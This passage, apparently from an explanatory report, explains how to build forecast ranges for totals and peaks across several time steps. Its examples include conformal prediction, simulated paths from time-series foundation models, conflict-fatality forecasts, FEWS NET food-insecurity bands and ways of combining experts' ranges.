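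The proof needs only two weeks, each with the same distribution as before (mean 100, standard deviation 20). The chance that the two-week total exceeds 240 depends on how the weeks are related, even though the weekly forecasts stay the same. It is about 16% if the second week always matches the first and about 8% if the weeks are independent. If the second week is always as far below 100 as the first is above it, the chance is zero, because the total is always exactly 200.

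Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasting problems into six tasks. The table applies each task to the ministry and shows to what extent a correct distribution for each week is enough to solve it, without any assumption about how the weeks are related.

| Task | The ministry's question | What weekly distributions provide |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise intervals | How many patients will arrive in week 3? | A full answer |
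| Pathwise bands | Within what limits will all four weeks stay? | A cautious band, by Bonferroni |
| Event probabilities | How likely are more than 500 patients in total? | No single answer |
| Threshold crossing | When will admissions first pass 130? | No single answer |
| Window aggregates | How many patients will arrive over the four weeks? | The average, but no range |
| Scenario generation | What could a bad month look like, week by week? | No complete scenario |

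The chance that all four weeks are above 100 is 1 in 16 if the weeks are independent, but 1 in 5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A manager who wrongly assumed independence would therefore put the risk of a month with no quiet week for staff to recover at about a third of its true value.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of totals with measures that assess each step separately because, they argue, such tasks need only per-step distributions. Those distributions are enough for the average total but not for its range, as the gap between ± 66 and ± 104 shows. They themselves warn elsewhere in the paper that the quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles.

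Most of the new general-purpose forecasting models, known as time-series foundation models, only forecast each step separately. These large models are trained on many different series and can forecast a new one with little or no extra training. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 foundation and related models published up to October 2025 by the richest output each model's developers proposed. Of these, 28 gave only point forecasts, 7 gave a parametric distribution for each step, 7 gave quantiles for each step and 11 gave simulated paths. So 42 of the 53, or 79%, could not directly supply a range for a total or a peak.

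That figure probably overstates the problem a little. The classification treats DeepAR and Toto as per-step models, but *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as generating forecasts one stretch at a time, each conditional on the one before, which produces whole paths.

### Getting whole paths

Developers have sometimes chosen to give up paths. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) explains that Chronos, a 2024 model from Amazon, turns a series into tokens and generates future paths token by token, as a language model writes text. Its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 instead output quantiles for each step, which made them faster and more accurate on the usual tests. Those tests score each step separately, so they favor this change and don't measure how losing the paths affects anyone planning for a total.

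Forecasters can add the correlation between weeks after a model has forecast each week separately. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, do this with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. They measure the correlation between consecutive values in the past series and assume it weakens as weeks get further apart. They then draw a set of correlated random ranks, such as the 80th percentile for week 1 and the 70th for week 2, and look up the value at each rank in the model's forecast for that week.

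The resulting paths were about as good as paths generated one step at a time, and often better, because early errors did not compound. On one set of daily series, the method was between 4 and 100 times faster, depending on the model. But the correlation comes from past data, so it can mislead when an epidemic starts to behave in a new way.

Amazon released PathFM, which generates complete paths directly, in October 2026. Yao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 94 tasks that scores forecasts of the total, the peak, the first crossing of a threshold and the general shape of the paths. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating last season's values.

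Their most informative experiment kept all 128 of PathFM's simulated values at every step and changed only which values belonged to the same path. The original paths scored 0.552. Linking the values with a correlation estimated from past data, as Baron and colleagues do, gave 0.532, and linking them at random gave 0.467. Any test of single steps would rate the three sets as identical, so the differences came entirely from how the values were linked across steps.

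PathFM's lead over other models is less clear. Google's TimesFM-3, which outputs only per-step quantiles, scored 0.545 once Yao and colleagues had added a correlation estimated from past data. PathFM scored 0.546, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PathFM did better on peaks and TimesFM-3 on totals. PathFM had a significant advantage when each model was given only the last 64 values of a series, as is the case for many public agencies. The correlation is hard to estimate from so little history.

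Paths are also becoming available in commercial tools. Perez-Diaz and colleagues listed Nixtla's TimeGPT as a point forecaster, but the company's *What Is Forecast Simulation?* now shows users how to generate up to 10,000 paths. Its example simulates 14 days of demand for a product that sells about 100 units a day. Of 100 simulated paths, 80% have a total between 1,386 and 1,410 units, and 11% have at least one day with demand below 80. With only 100 paths, the standard error on that 11% is about 3 percentage points, so Nixtla recommends hundreds or thousands of paths for estimating probabilities.

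A treasury may need paths that cover several quantities at once, because a budget total depends on inflation, output and interest rates. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, gives the example of a high-inflation scenario with matching paths for output and interest rates. Separate ranges for each quantity would not show whether high inflation and high interest rates occur together.

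Generating more paths reduces the random error in an estimate but does not correct a model whose ranges are too narrow. Even with 512 paths per forecast, the 90% per-step ranges from the larger version of PathFM contained the outcome only 86.5% of the time. Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise forecasters to check any band from simulated paths against outcomes the model has not seen and, if they need a guarantee, to adjust its width by conformal calibration, which uses past errors.

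## Building the range from past errors or simulated paths

A forecaster can build a range for a total or a peak from a model that generates whole paths or from a record of how far earlier forecasts missed. Either way, it helps to treat the total or the peak itself as the quantity to forecast, because combining the weekly ranges doesn't generally give the right range for either.

### Simulating the total

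OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, works through an example for Australian gas over six months:

1. Fit a model to the monthly figures. The textbook uses exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the level (and of any trend or seasonal pattern) and moves it part of the way towards each new figure.
2. Draw a random error for month 1 and update the model as if the resulting figure had really occurred. Then draw an error for month 2, and carry on to month 6. This makes one path.
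3. Repeat until there are 10,000 paths, and add up the six months of each.
4. Sort the 10,000 totals. For an 80% range, take the 10% and 90% quantiles.

In the textbook's units, the 80% range runs from 263 to 301 and the 95% range from 254 to 311, around an average of 282. To get a range for the peak, the forecaster takes each path's highest month in step 3 and changes nothing else. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022), a post on the blog Minimize Regret, explains that whole paths turn hard questions into summing and counting.

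The updating in step 2 is what links the months. Suppose weekly hospital admissions follow a smoothing model whose level moves by half of each week's surprise, and the surprises are independent with a standard deviation of 20. A surprise in week 1 counts once in that week and half as much in each of the three later weeks, so it enters the four-week total 2.5 times. Surprises in weeks 2, 3 and 4 enter 2, 1.5 and 1 times. The standard deviation of the total is therefore

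20 × √(2.5² + 2² + 1.5² + 1²) ≈ 73,

and the 90% range is the point forecast ± 121. If the level never moved, it would be ± 66.

The forecaster can draw the random errors from a bell curve or from the model's own past errors. Chatfield calls the second approach resampling, and statisticians also call it bootstrapping. It keeps any skew in the past errors, such as a tendency for the largest misses to be underestimates.

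### Replaying the method on past windows

Simulated ranges depend on the model being roughly right. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, studied an alternative that makes no such demand. The forecaster runs the same method on old data and measures how badly it would have done. Lee and Scholtes looked at forecasts of a single future value, but the recipe works just as well for the ministry's four-week total:

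1. Take a fixed stretch of history, say 52 weeks, and use only that to forecast the total for the next four weeks.
2. Subtract the forecast from the actual total and record the error.
3. Move the stretch forward by one week and repeat until the data run out. With 95 weeks of data, this produces 40 errors.
4. Sort the errors and add the 5% and 95% quantiles to today's forecast.

Suppose the three lowest of the ministry's 40 errors are −70, −62 and −55 patients, and the four highest are +88, +97, +110 and +150. For a 90% range, Lee and Scholtes's rule uses the 3rd and 39th smallest errors, −55 and +110, so the range around a forecast of 460 is 405 to 570. It extends further above the forecast than below it because the method's largest errors were underestimates.

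The replay also corrects bias. A ministry that forecasts the peak by taking its highest weekly point forecast usually guesses too low, as the first example of hospital admissions showed. The recorded errors are then positive on average, so adding their quantiles moves the whole range up.

Lee and Scholtes proved that with enough data these ranges reach their stated level whatever the forecasting method, though a poor method produces a wide range. The proof assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and that a long record reveals that behaviour. In their simulations, forecasts up to ten steps ahead were fairly reliable with more than 120 observations.

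The main limitation is that the width doesn't depend on current conditions. The ministry would publish a range 165 patients wide both in a calm month and in the first weeks of an epidemic, so its ranges could be right on average but wrong in most epidemics.

The idea dates from 1971, when Williams and Goodman applied it to counts of business telephone lines. According to Chatfield, forecasters made little use of it afterwards, presumably because it needed more computing power than most of them had.

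### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the same kind of errors but chooses the quantile so that the coverage is guaranteed, under one assumption. "Split" means that the errors come from data the forecaster held back when fitting the model. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, gives the standard rule. With *m* past errors, ignore their signs, sort them by size and take the one at position

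(*m* + 1) × stated level, rounded up.

With 40 past errors and a 90% level, 41 × 0.9 = 36.9, which rounds up to 37, so the 37th smallest absolute error sets the half-width of the range. For the ministry, that error is 88, so the range around its forecast of 460 is 372 to 548.

If the next error is of the same kind as the 40 on record, it is equally likely to take any of the 41 places when all of them are sorted by size. The chance that it lands in one of the first 37 is therefore 37/41, or 90.2%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor. By the same counting, the replay method falls slightly short, because the interval between the 3rd and 39th errors covers only 36 of the 41 possible places, or 88%.

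The method needs at least nine past windows for a 90% range and at least nineteen for a 95% range. With fewer, the rule requires an error larger than any on record, so the range becomes infinite.

All three of the ministry's misses under the symmetric rule were underestimates, so the range is least reliable at the high end, where hospitals run out of beds. Taking the 2nd and 39th signed errors instead gives a range of 398 to 570, with the same 37-in-41 guarantee and the risk of a miss split evenly between the two ends. That guarantee is an average over all the sets of 40 windows the ministry could have recorded. For any one set, the range's true coverage will usually be between 82% and 97%.

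The guarantee assumes that the 41 windows, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, past and future windows have to be alike in distribution.

Seasonal changes in error size can make the range hold less often than intended. Suppose that 20 of the ministry's 40 windows fall in summer, when there is hardly any flu and errors are tiny. The 37th smallest of all 40 errors is then only the 17th smallest of the winter errors, so the "90%" range has a 17-in-21 (81%) chance of holding in winter. Calibrating on the 20 winter windows alone and using the 19th smallest error fixes this. Dividing each error by the forecast can also help if errors grow in proportion to admissions.

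Trends, sudden changes and overlapping windows also break the assumption. Forty four-week windows that start one week apart cover only 43 weeks of outcomes, which is enough for just ten windows that don't overlap. Neighbouring windows share three of their four weeks, so one bad month shows up as several large errors. He and Yang derive bounds on how much this overlap can distort coverage, and the bounds get worse as the horizon grows relative to the record.

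### Why the ranges come out too narrow

Almost all ranges from time-series models are too narrow, according to *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, Hyndsight. In Hyndman's tests of exponential smoothing, 95% ranges contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. Simulation alone doesn't fix this. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) notes that the simulated ranges of two standard families of models were even narrower than the ranges from their formulas.

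Part of the reason is that forecasters treat estimates as exact. As *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) explains, the standard range for a regression allows for new random variation but assumes the estimated coefficients have no error. Fisher's formula included estimation error through the 1/5 under its square root.

The omission does more damage to totals than to single weeks. Suppose weekly admissions are independent with standard deviation σ, and the ministry estimates their average from *n* past weeks. Over a horizon of *H* weeks, the random variation partly cancels out, and its variance is *H*σ². An error in the average doesn't cancel, because it pushes every week the same way. It contributes *H*²σ²/*n*, so

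standard deviation of the total's error = σ × √(*H* + *H*²/*n*).

With a year of data, the second term widens the range for a four-week total by only 4%. For a 52-week total, the two terms are equal, and a 90% range that leaves out the second term contains the outcome only about three-quarters of the time.

A count of future events in a clinical trial is a total of this kind. In the simulations of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026), ranges that treated the best estimates as exact always had lower coverage than bootstrap ranges, which allow for estimation error. Simulated paths can allow for it in a similar way, by drawing a new set of plausible parameters before each path. Bayesian models do this by default. The Bayesian smoothing model in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* had better coverage than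 the other models in most comparisons, though its ranges were still slightly too narrow. For yearly series, 97.2% of outcomes fell below its 99% quantile.

Chatfield thinks parameter error is usually a smaller problem than choosing the wrong model, at least with more than about 50 observations. The best-fitting model also makes smaller errors on the data used to fit it than on new data. When Chatfield and Julian Faraway fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of errors on the fitting data. The ratio was higher for more complicated networks.

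In an older study, Gardner built 95% ranges from fitting errors with Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires about 4.5 standard deviations on each side, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution. Ranges that wide should hardly ever miss if forecast errors resemble fitting errors. On 111 series they contained 95.8% of outcomes, so nearly all the extra width was needed to reach 95%. This is a good reason to take errors from replayed forecasts and never from the fit.

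Evidence is scarcer at long horizons. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested 68% ranges for averages over 10, 25 and 50 years, using 136 series of roughly 150 years each. Their best simple models were an autoregression, in which a fixed fraction of each year's deviation carries over to the next year, and a random walk, in which the whole deviation carries over. The autoregression suited variables that return to a norm, such as GDP growth, and the random walk suited persistent ones, such as interest rates. The table gives the median coverage across series, with the middle half of the results in brackets.

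| Years averaged | Most test windows without overlap | Autoregression, variables that return to a norm | Random walk, persistent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 4 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 2 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

The results at 50 years are erratic, which the median doesn't show, and Lunsford and West conclude that no model is well calibrated at that horizon. They chose 68% ranges because so few independent windows give almost no information about the tails. Past errors alone couldn't produce a 68% range from two windows, since the conformal rule needs at least three.

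The choice of model matters more than any fine adjustment. Ranges from a model that treats years as independent contained the 10-year average of persistent variables only 13% of the time. Using a random walk for variables that return to a norm is the opposite mistake. The random walk's ranges contained nearly every 50-year average, but they were typically 24 times as wide as the independent model's.

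### Series that drift

When a series keeps changing, the forecaster can let recent misses adjust the range. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this with one line of arithmetic:

next miss rate to aim for = current one + γ × (target − 1 if the range just missed, or target − 0 if it held).

With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the next forecast uses a 94.5% range. A hit would instead raise the rate from 10% to 10.5%. Nine hits offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% however the series behaves.

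Oancea compared this rule with six other methods on 48 economic and financial series, using 90% ranges for single periods. Plain split conformal contained the outcome 78% of the time on average, and 52% on its worst series. The adaptive rule averaged 88%. Oancea's own method, which also weights past errors by how closely their circumstances resemble the present, averaged 89% and stayed at or above 80% on every series, but its ranges were wider. A "strongly adaptive" method had the best interval score, which combines width and misses, on 32 of the 48 series, but it contained the outcome less than 85% of the time on 20 of them. An agency that is publicly accountable for its stated level would probably prefer the wider ranges.

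These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Twenty-eight of the series are European inflation rates that went through the same surge in 2021–23, so there are far fewer than 48 independent tests. Oancea also trained the forecasting model once and never updated it, which puts plain split conformal at a disadvantage. The plain approach can be enough on calmer data, as a multi-step version met its target efficiently on the monthly sales series that Sabashvili tested. Oancea also found that the elaborate weighting accounted for only a small part of the new method's reliability.

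For a total over a long horizon, the harder problem is that feedback comes slowly. The adaptive rule guarantees that after *T* forecasts the miss rate is within (1 + 2γ)/(γ*T*) of the target. With γ = 0.05, that is 22 percentage points after 100 forecasts and about 2 points after 1,000. An office that forecasts one hurricane season a year would need 1,000 years to reach the 2-point bound. The rule generally does better than this worst case, but it is better suited to forecasts that an agency issues weekly or daily.

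Most recent multi-step methods target each step or the whole path. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) keeps the long-run miss rate at each step on target and lets users set preferences across the horizon, such as smooth ranges or priority for the near term. On hourly wind power and bike rentals, the coverage of He and Yang's method varied less across conditions than that of competing methods, with ranges of similar width. A forecaster who needs a range for a total can still apply single-step methods to the errors in the total.

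For routine work, the R package *conformalForecast* (2026) extends its ranges as new data arrive without recalculating the old ones. It keeps every range it has issued, which an agency needs to check its own coverage. The package's example is electricity prices in five Australian regions.

### A fixed date and a shrinking horizon

Calendar-year growth is a horizon aggregate with a fixed end date, so a forecast of 2026 growth made in October should have a much narrower range than one made in January. Past errors are hard to use for setting these ranges because they are spread over many lead times. The German data in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* contain 1,307 errors by ten institutions from 1991 to 2022, at 525 different distances from the end of the target year, or an average of about 2.5 errors per distance.

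Fabian Krüger and Hendrik Plett solve this by also using errors from neighbouring lead times and requiring uncertainty to grow with lead time. Their simplest version assumes a bell curve whose standard deviation rises along an S-shaped curve. A looser version assumes only that errors are symmetric and tend to get larger as lead time increases. They also average the quantiles of three versions, and the resulting 80% ranges contained 81% of outcomes for German growth, 77% for US growth and 78% for US inflation.

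In mid-September, the looser version's 80% range for German growth is ± 0.34 percentage points for the current year and ± 2.01 points for the next. News reports often print the two years' forecasts side by side as if they were equally reliable.

The ratio follows from how annual growth is calculated. Annual growth compares one year's average GDP with the previous year's, and it is approximately a weighted sum of 103 weekly growth rates, with the most weight on the weeks around the start of the target year. In mid-September, 15 weeks before the year ends, the remaining weeks carry only about 4% of the weight for this year's growth. For next year's growth, the weeks after mid-September carry about 75% of the weight, so about a quarter falls on weeks that have already passed.

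The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Krüger and Plett estimated each year's ranges from all the other years, including later ones. The method also failed in 2020, when growth fell far outside ranges built on calmer years.

The same logic applies to a hospital season. With independent weeks like those in the earlier example, the 90% range for the four-week total starts at ± 66 patients and narrows to ± 57, ± 47 and ± 33 as the first three weekly counts come in. The season's peak can't be lower than the highest weekly count so far, so a range for the peak should exclude anything below that count.

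### Rare large outcomes: deaths in armed conflict

Good results in easy summers can hide a forecast's failures in winter, and conflict forecasts have the same problem in a more extreme form. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, used one of the models behind VIEWS, a violence early-warning project, to forecast deaths in each country and month from 2000 to 2022. About 87% of these country-months had no deaths, and the deadliest 1% accounted for nearly three-quarters of all deaths.

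With those proportions, a 90% range can reach its target by containing the outcome in every month without deaths and in only a quarter of the months with them (0.867 + 0.133 × 0.25 ≈ 0.90). Standard conformal prediction contained the outcome 92% of the time overall, 98% in months without deaths and 52% in months with them. Most of the alternatives also had low coverage in months with deaths. A range based on the Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, contained the outcome in only 32% of those months.

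Bin-conditional conformal prediction calibrates separately for each bin of outcomes. The forecaster chooses the bins, such as zero, 1 to 20 and over 20 deaths, and sorts past errors by the bin the actual outcome fell in. For each bin, the forecaster finds the error size that 90% of its cases stay within. The final range contains every number of deaths whose distance from the forecast is within the error size for its bin.

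Suppose the forecast is 5 deaths and a single cut-off of 4 for all months gives a range of 1 to 9. Now suppose each bin has its own cut-off, with 2 for the zero bin, 12 for the middle bin and 60 for the top bin. Zero is 5 away from the forecast, more than its cut-off of 2, so it drops out. The middle bin contributes 1 to 17 and the top bin 21 to 65. The forecaster can leave these as two ranges with a gap between them or close the gap to get a single range of 1 to 65, which is about seven times as wide as the original.

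In 1,000 random splits of the real data, two bins were enough to bring coverage to 90% both in months with deaths and in months without. However, the binned ranges were wider than those of the other methods, and each extra bin widened them further. Randahl and colleagues plot the widths but give no figures. In months without deaths, the range wrongly excluded zero one time in ten, up from one in fifty.

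A bin's average coverage can also hide poor coverage of some outcomes within it. In a simulation with skewed outcomes, standard conformal ranges contained 64% of the largest quarter of outcomes. Using two bins raised that only to 80%, because the ranges for the upper bin contained all of its smaller outcomes but too few of its larger ones. Using four bins raised it to 90%.

The random splits mixed early and late months, which assumes that the way wars develop does not change over time. Randahl and colleagues report similar results from a single split by date, though the ranges covered the largest outcomes slightly less often than intended. Applying the method to yearly totals would also leave fewer cases, since each country would supply one a year instead of twelve, and every bin needs at least nine for a 90% range.

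*pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) presents an R package for the method, with an example on turnout in US counties. The package needs only point forecasts and held-back cases with known outcomes, so it works with any model, whereas earlier packages mostly tied the user to one kind. Forecasters can use it to compare ordinary conformal ranges, bootstrap ranges and ranges from an assumed distribution on the same forecasts.

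Its other conformal options suit other kinds of uneven data. It can calibrate separately for known groups, such as regions, and merge groups with similar errors when some have too few cases. It can also give more weight to past cases that are close to the new one. Weighting by closeness in time would roughly adjust for drift.

### Matching the method to the data

| The data | Suitable method | Main risk |
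|---|---|---|
| A short record and a credible model that generates whole paths | Simulate paths and take quantiles of their totals or peaks | Too narrow unless the parameters vary from path to path |
| A stable series with more than about 120 observations and lopsided errors | Replay the method and use quantiles of the signed errors | Same width in calm and turbulent periods |
| At least 9 comparable past windows and a forecasting method of any kind | Split conformal on the aggregate's errors, for a 90% range | Past windows that overlap or come from another season |
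| A drifting series with frequent forecasts and quick outcomes | Adaptive conformal | Slow to correct itself when outcomes arrive once a year |
| A fixed end date and errors at many lead times | Pool neighbouring lead times and make uncertainty grow with distance | A shock unlike any in the record |
| Mostly zeros, with a few very large outcomes | Bin-conditional conformal | Very wide ranges, or too few cases in the top bin |
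| Horizons of 10 to 25 years | A simple model matched to the series' persistence, with a 68% range | Choosing the wrong persistence |

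## Building the range from experts, several models or AI systems

Every method so far needs a model the forecaster trusts or a record of comparable errors. Analysts of a food crisis often have neither. Household surveys typically happen once a year, a new war may not closely resemble any earlier one, and food aid changes the outcome the analysts are trying to forecast. The range then has to come from the judgement of one team, several experts or a language model.

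### How FEWS NET estimates people in need

FEWS NET estimates how many people in each country need urgent food aid, whether or not they already receive it. It counts people in phase 3 ("Crisis") or higher on the five-phase Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from "Minimal" to "Famine". Households in phase 3 either go short of food or get just enough by giving up things they need to earn a living.

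The forecast starts from the scenario that FEWS NET's analysts consider most likely. *How We Make Projections* describes the same eight steps they follow every four months to build it. They choose the area and period, classify current conditions, write down assumptions about the next eight months, and work out how those assumptions would affect poor households' income and then their food. They classify the households, then the whole area, and list events that could change the result.

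FEWS NET uses what it calls convergence of evidence to turn a scenario into a number of people. Suppose a district has 400,000 people and analysts expect 30%, or 120,000, to be in phase 3 or worse. A survey from eight months ago points to 100,000, and a similar drought some years ago left 150,000 in need. The analysts judge how far to trust each source and settle on a figure without a formula. Where sources cover different districts, the analysts add up the results.

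The annual figure is a peak, the highest number of people in need in a 12-month period. The peak often lasts two or three months, during the lean season before the harvest. FEWS NET reviews the figure at least twice a year, and since 2024 has scheduled these reviews for March and July to fit the US government's budget planning. Country peaks don't add up to a regional peak when they fall in different months. If two countries each need aid for 5 million people at the peak and 3 million otherwise, but one peaks in February and the other in August, the two together never need aid for more than 8 million. FEWS NET's monthly brief avoids this problem by forecasting the same month for every country, about seven months ahead.

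FEWS NET says it publishes a range because the data are limited and uneven in quality, and because the estimate relies on expert judgement. Both are good reasons, but neither determines how wide the range should be.

### What the width of the bands means

FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief June 2026* (2026) covers 26 countries. These are six of its projections for December 2026:

| Country | People in need | Width of the band | Width as a share of the midpoint |
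|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 20.0–20.99 million | 1 million | 5% |
| Somalia | 5.0–5.99 million | 1 million | 18% |
| Haiti | 3.0–3.49 million | 500,000 | 15% |
| Malawi | 1.0–1.49 million | 500,000 | 40% |
| Honduras | 500,000–749,999 | 250,000 | 40% |
| El Salvador | 100,000–249,999 | 150,000 | 86% |

The width of each band depends on the number of people in need. Every country with 5 million or more people in need gets a band of 1 million, so Sudan has the narrowest band relative to that number, even though it is in its fourth year of war and at risk of famine. The bands for June, the current month, are also as wide as those for December, although analysts should know much more about June than about a month half a year away. Sudan's band for June was 21.0–21.99 million. The bands work like rounding, and the brief attaches no probability to them.

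The ranges describe the most likely scenario. The brief separately reports a risk of famine in parts of Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia if events go worse than expected. A longer siege or a failed harvest could also push the number in need above the band, so its upper end is not a worst case.

The published range for the total is 115–125 million. This is narrower than the range of about 112 to 127.5 million from adding the ends of the country bands, as it should be when countries' errors partly cancel. If the country bands captured all the uncertainty and the errors were independent, a 90% range for the total would be only about 118 to 121 million. The wider published range is more believable, because a drought or a jump in fuel prices affects many countries at once.

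### How accurate the projections have been

Nobody can count the people who were in need, so evaluators compare each projection with FEWS NET's own later assessment of the same place. They test the phases assigned to areas, and the coverage of the ranges for people in need remains unknown. Anyone testing that coverage would also have to choose between public and government-only values, which *Acutely Food Insecure Population Estimates* from FEWS NET describes as separate and sometimes different.

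The phase projections were 84% accurate across 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020, according to Backer and Billing (2021) in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*. Accuracy fell sharply as severity rose, and the projections tended to be too pessimistic. For famine, accuracy was only 29%, according to *Five levels of famine prevention*. Some of the famine forecasts that proved wrong may have prompted aid that prevented the famine.

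*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security* (2024) covers reports since 2016 from 24 African countries and Yemen. FEWS NET's near-term projections were right 78% of the time, while repeating the previous phase was right 76% of the time. Repeating the previous phase can never warn of a change, so the two-point gap understates what the analysts add. The small gap does mean that most of the 78% comes from places where little changed. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia.

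*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025 with later assessments. The projections mostly reached four to eight months ahead. The projected phase matched the assessed phase 61.8% of the time, was too severe 26.6% of the time and too mild 11.6% of the time. Nearly all the misses were by a single phase, so a range of one phase either side would have contained the assessed phase about 97% of the time. But that range would have been nearly useless, because for an area projected at phase 3 it runs from "Stressed" to "Emergency".

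The multi-agency partnership that runs the IPC makes its own projections for Somalia. The two groups rated current conditions almost identically, with average phases of 2.26 and 2.28, but their projections differed. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected phase 4 or 5 in 20–30% of months, while the IPC partnership did so in no more than 10%. FEWS NET looks further ahead, which may explain some of the gap. An aid agency that has both forecasts still has to decide how to use them.

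### Combining ranges that disagree

Suppose two experts forecast how many refugees a border town will have to feed next winter. One expects a ceasefire to hold and gives a 90% range of 10 to 20 thousand. The other expects it to collapse and gives 30 to 40 thousand. The table shows four ways to combine their ranges, and the probability that the outcome falls inside each combined range if the two experts are equally likely to be right. It assumes that each expert's forecast follows a bell curve.

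| Method | Result | Chance of containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope, from the lowest end to the highest | 10 to 40 | 95% |
| Averaged endpoints | 20 to 30 | 5% |
| Pooled distributions, as one range | 11 to 39 | 90% |
| Pooled distributions, as two ranges | 10 to 20 and 30 to 40 | 90% |

Averaging the endpoints of the two experts' ranges puts the forecast where neither expert expects the outcome. Pooling averages the probabilities that the experts give to each value, which keeps both peaks and the gap between them. A single range drawn from the pool has to include that gap. Publishing a separate range for each peak takes 20 units of width in total instead of 28, and it shows the town that it should plan for a ceasefire or a collapse rather than something in between.

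Averaging makes much more sense when the experts are estimating the same thing and differ by chance. If two agronomists sample different fields to estimate one harvest, and one sample comes out high and the other low, averaging cancels part of the error. Krüger and Plett averaged quantiles for economic growth in a case like this, since the three versions they combined had all learned from the same past errors. When ranges largely overlap, averaging and pooling give similar results. For 10 to 20 and 12 to 22, averaging gives 11 to 21, and pooling gives a range less than one unit wider.

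The envelope suits a planner who has no basis for weighting the experts and wants limits that each of them would accept. But it widens as the planner consults more experts, so the town would publish a vaguer forecast despite having more information. If each range is 10 units wide and the midpoints scatter around a common value with a standard deviation of 5, the average envelope is about 16 units wide with two experts, 25 with ten and 32 with fifty.

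Combining forecasts also changes how often the range contains the outcome. Suppose need depends equally on the harvest, prices and fighting, which vary independently. One expert can foresee the harvest and another can foresee prices, but nobody can foresee the fighting. The table shows coverage when both experts give well-calibrated 90% ranges, and when both give ranges half as wide as they should be.

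| Range | Experts well calibrated | Experts' ranges half the right width |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 90% | 59% |
| Averaged endpoints | 94% | 66% |
| Pooled distributions | 96% | 77% |
| Envelope | 98% | 82% |

When the experts are calibrated, every combined range is wider than it needs to be, because the combined forecast uses more information than either expert has. Averaging adds the least unnecessary width. When the experts are overconfident, the extra width from pooling corrects only part of their error, so a forecaster who has a record of their past ranges should use it to widen new ones, for example by conformal calibration.

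One extreme forecast can also distort the average of several models. If the upper ends from five models for a hospital total are 520, 540, 550, 560 and 900 patients, the mean is 614 and the median is 550. The median is safer if the 900 comes from a software error, but riskier if only that model accounts for a new virus strain.

### A spread of best guesses

All of these methods start from ranges, but sometimes each expert gives only a best guess, as the five modelling teams did in the hospital example. The spread of the guesses then has no stated probability. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a well-known example of such a spread four times a year.

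In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections*, up to nineteen policymakers each give the value they consider most likely for growth, unemployment, inflation and the Fed's own interest rate. The Fed publishes the median, a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest figures, and a "range" from the lowest to the highest. This range shows how much the policymakers' most likely values differ, not how much the outcome could vary. It would be a 90% range for the outcome if the figures were nineteen random draws from the possible outcomes.

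In December 2021, policymakers' projections for the interest rate at the end of 2022 ranged from 0.4% to 1.1%. The rate ended that year between 4.25% and 4.5%. The policymakers had all expected inflation to subside, so they missed in the same direction, and adding more people with that view would not have widened the range enough. Each projection is also one person's view of what the rate should be if the economy develops as they expect, so the range is even less like a forecast of every possible outcome.

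In the same publication, the Federal Reserve lists the typical size of past forecast errors and estimates that outcomes should fall within that distance of a projection about 70% of the time. The policymakers' range has no such probability and shows how far they disagree, so the past errors are a better guide to how uncertain inflation is.

### Turning experts' ranges into one number

Sometimes a decision-maker has only the experts' ranges and needs a single forecast. The obvious method is to average the midpoints. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) worked out when this is safe for an outcome with known limits, such as 0 to 100. They compare each method with an ideal forecaster who knows everything all the experts know, and look for the method with the smallest extra squared error in the worst case. This is the same minimax regret rule, applied here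 to a forecast instead of an order of calendars.

Without further assumptions, no method of combining experts' ranges on a scale of 0 to 100 can guarantee better results than always forecasting 50. Suppose two experts each see a different coin toss, and the outcome is 100 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Each expert thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so each reports a range of 0 to 100. Together they have enough information to know the outcome, but it can't be worked out from their ranges.

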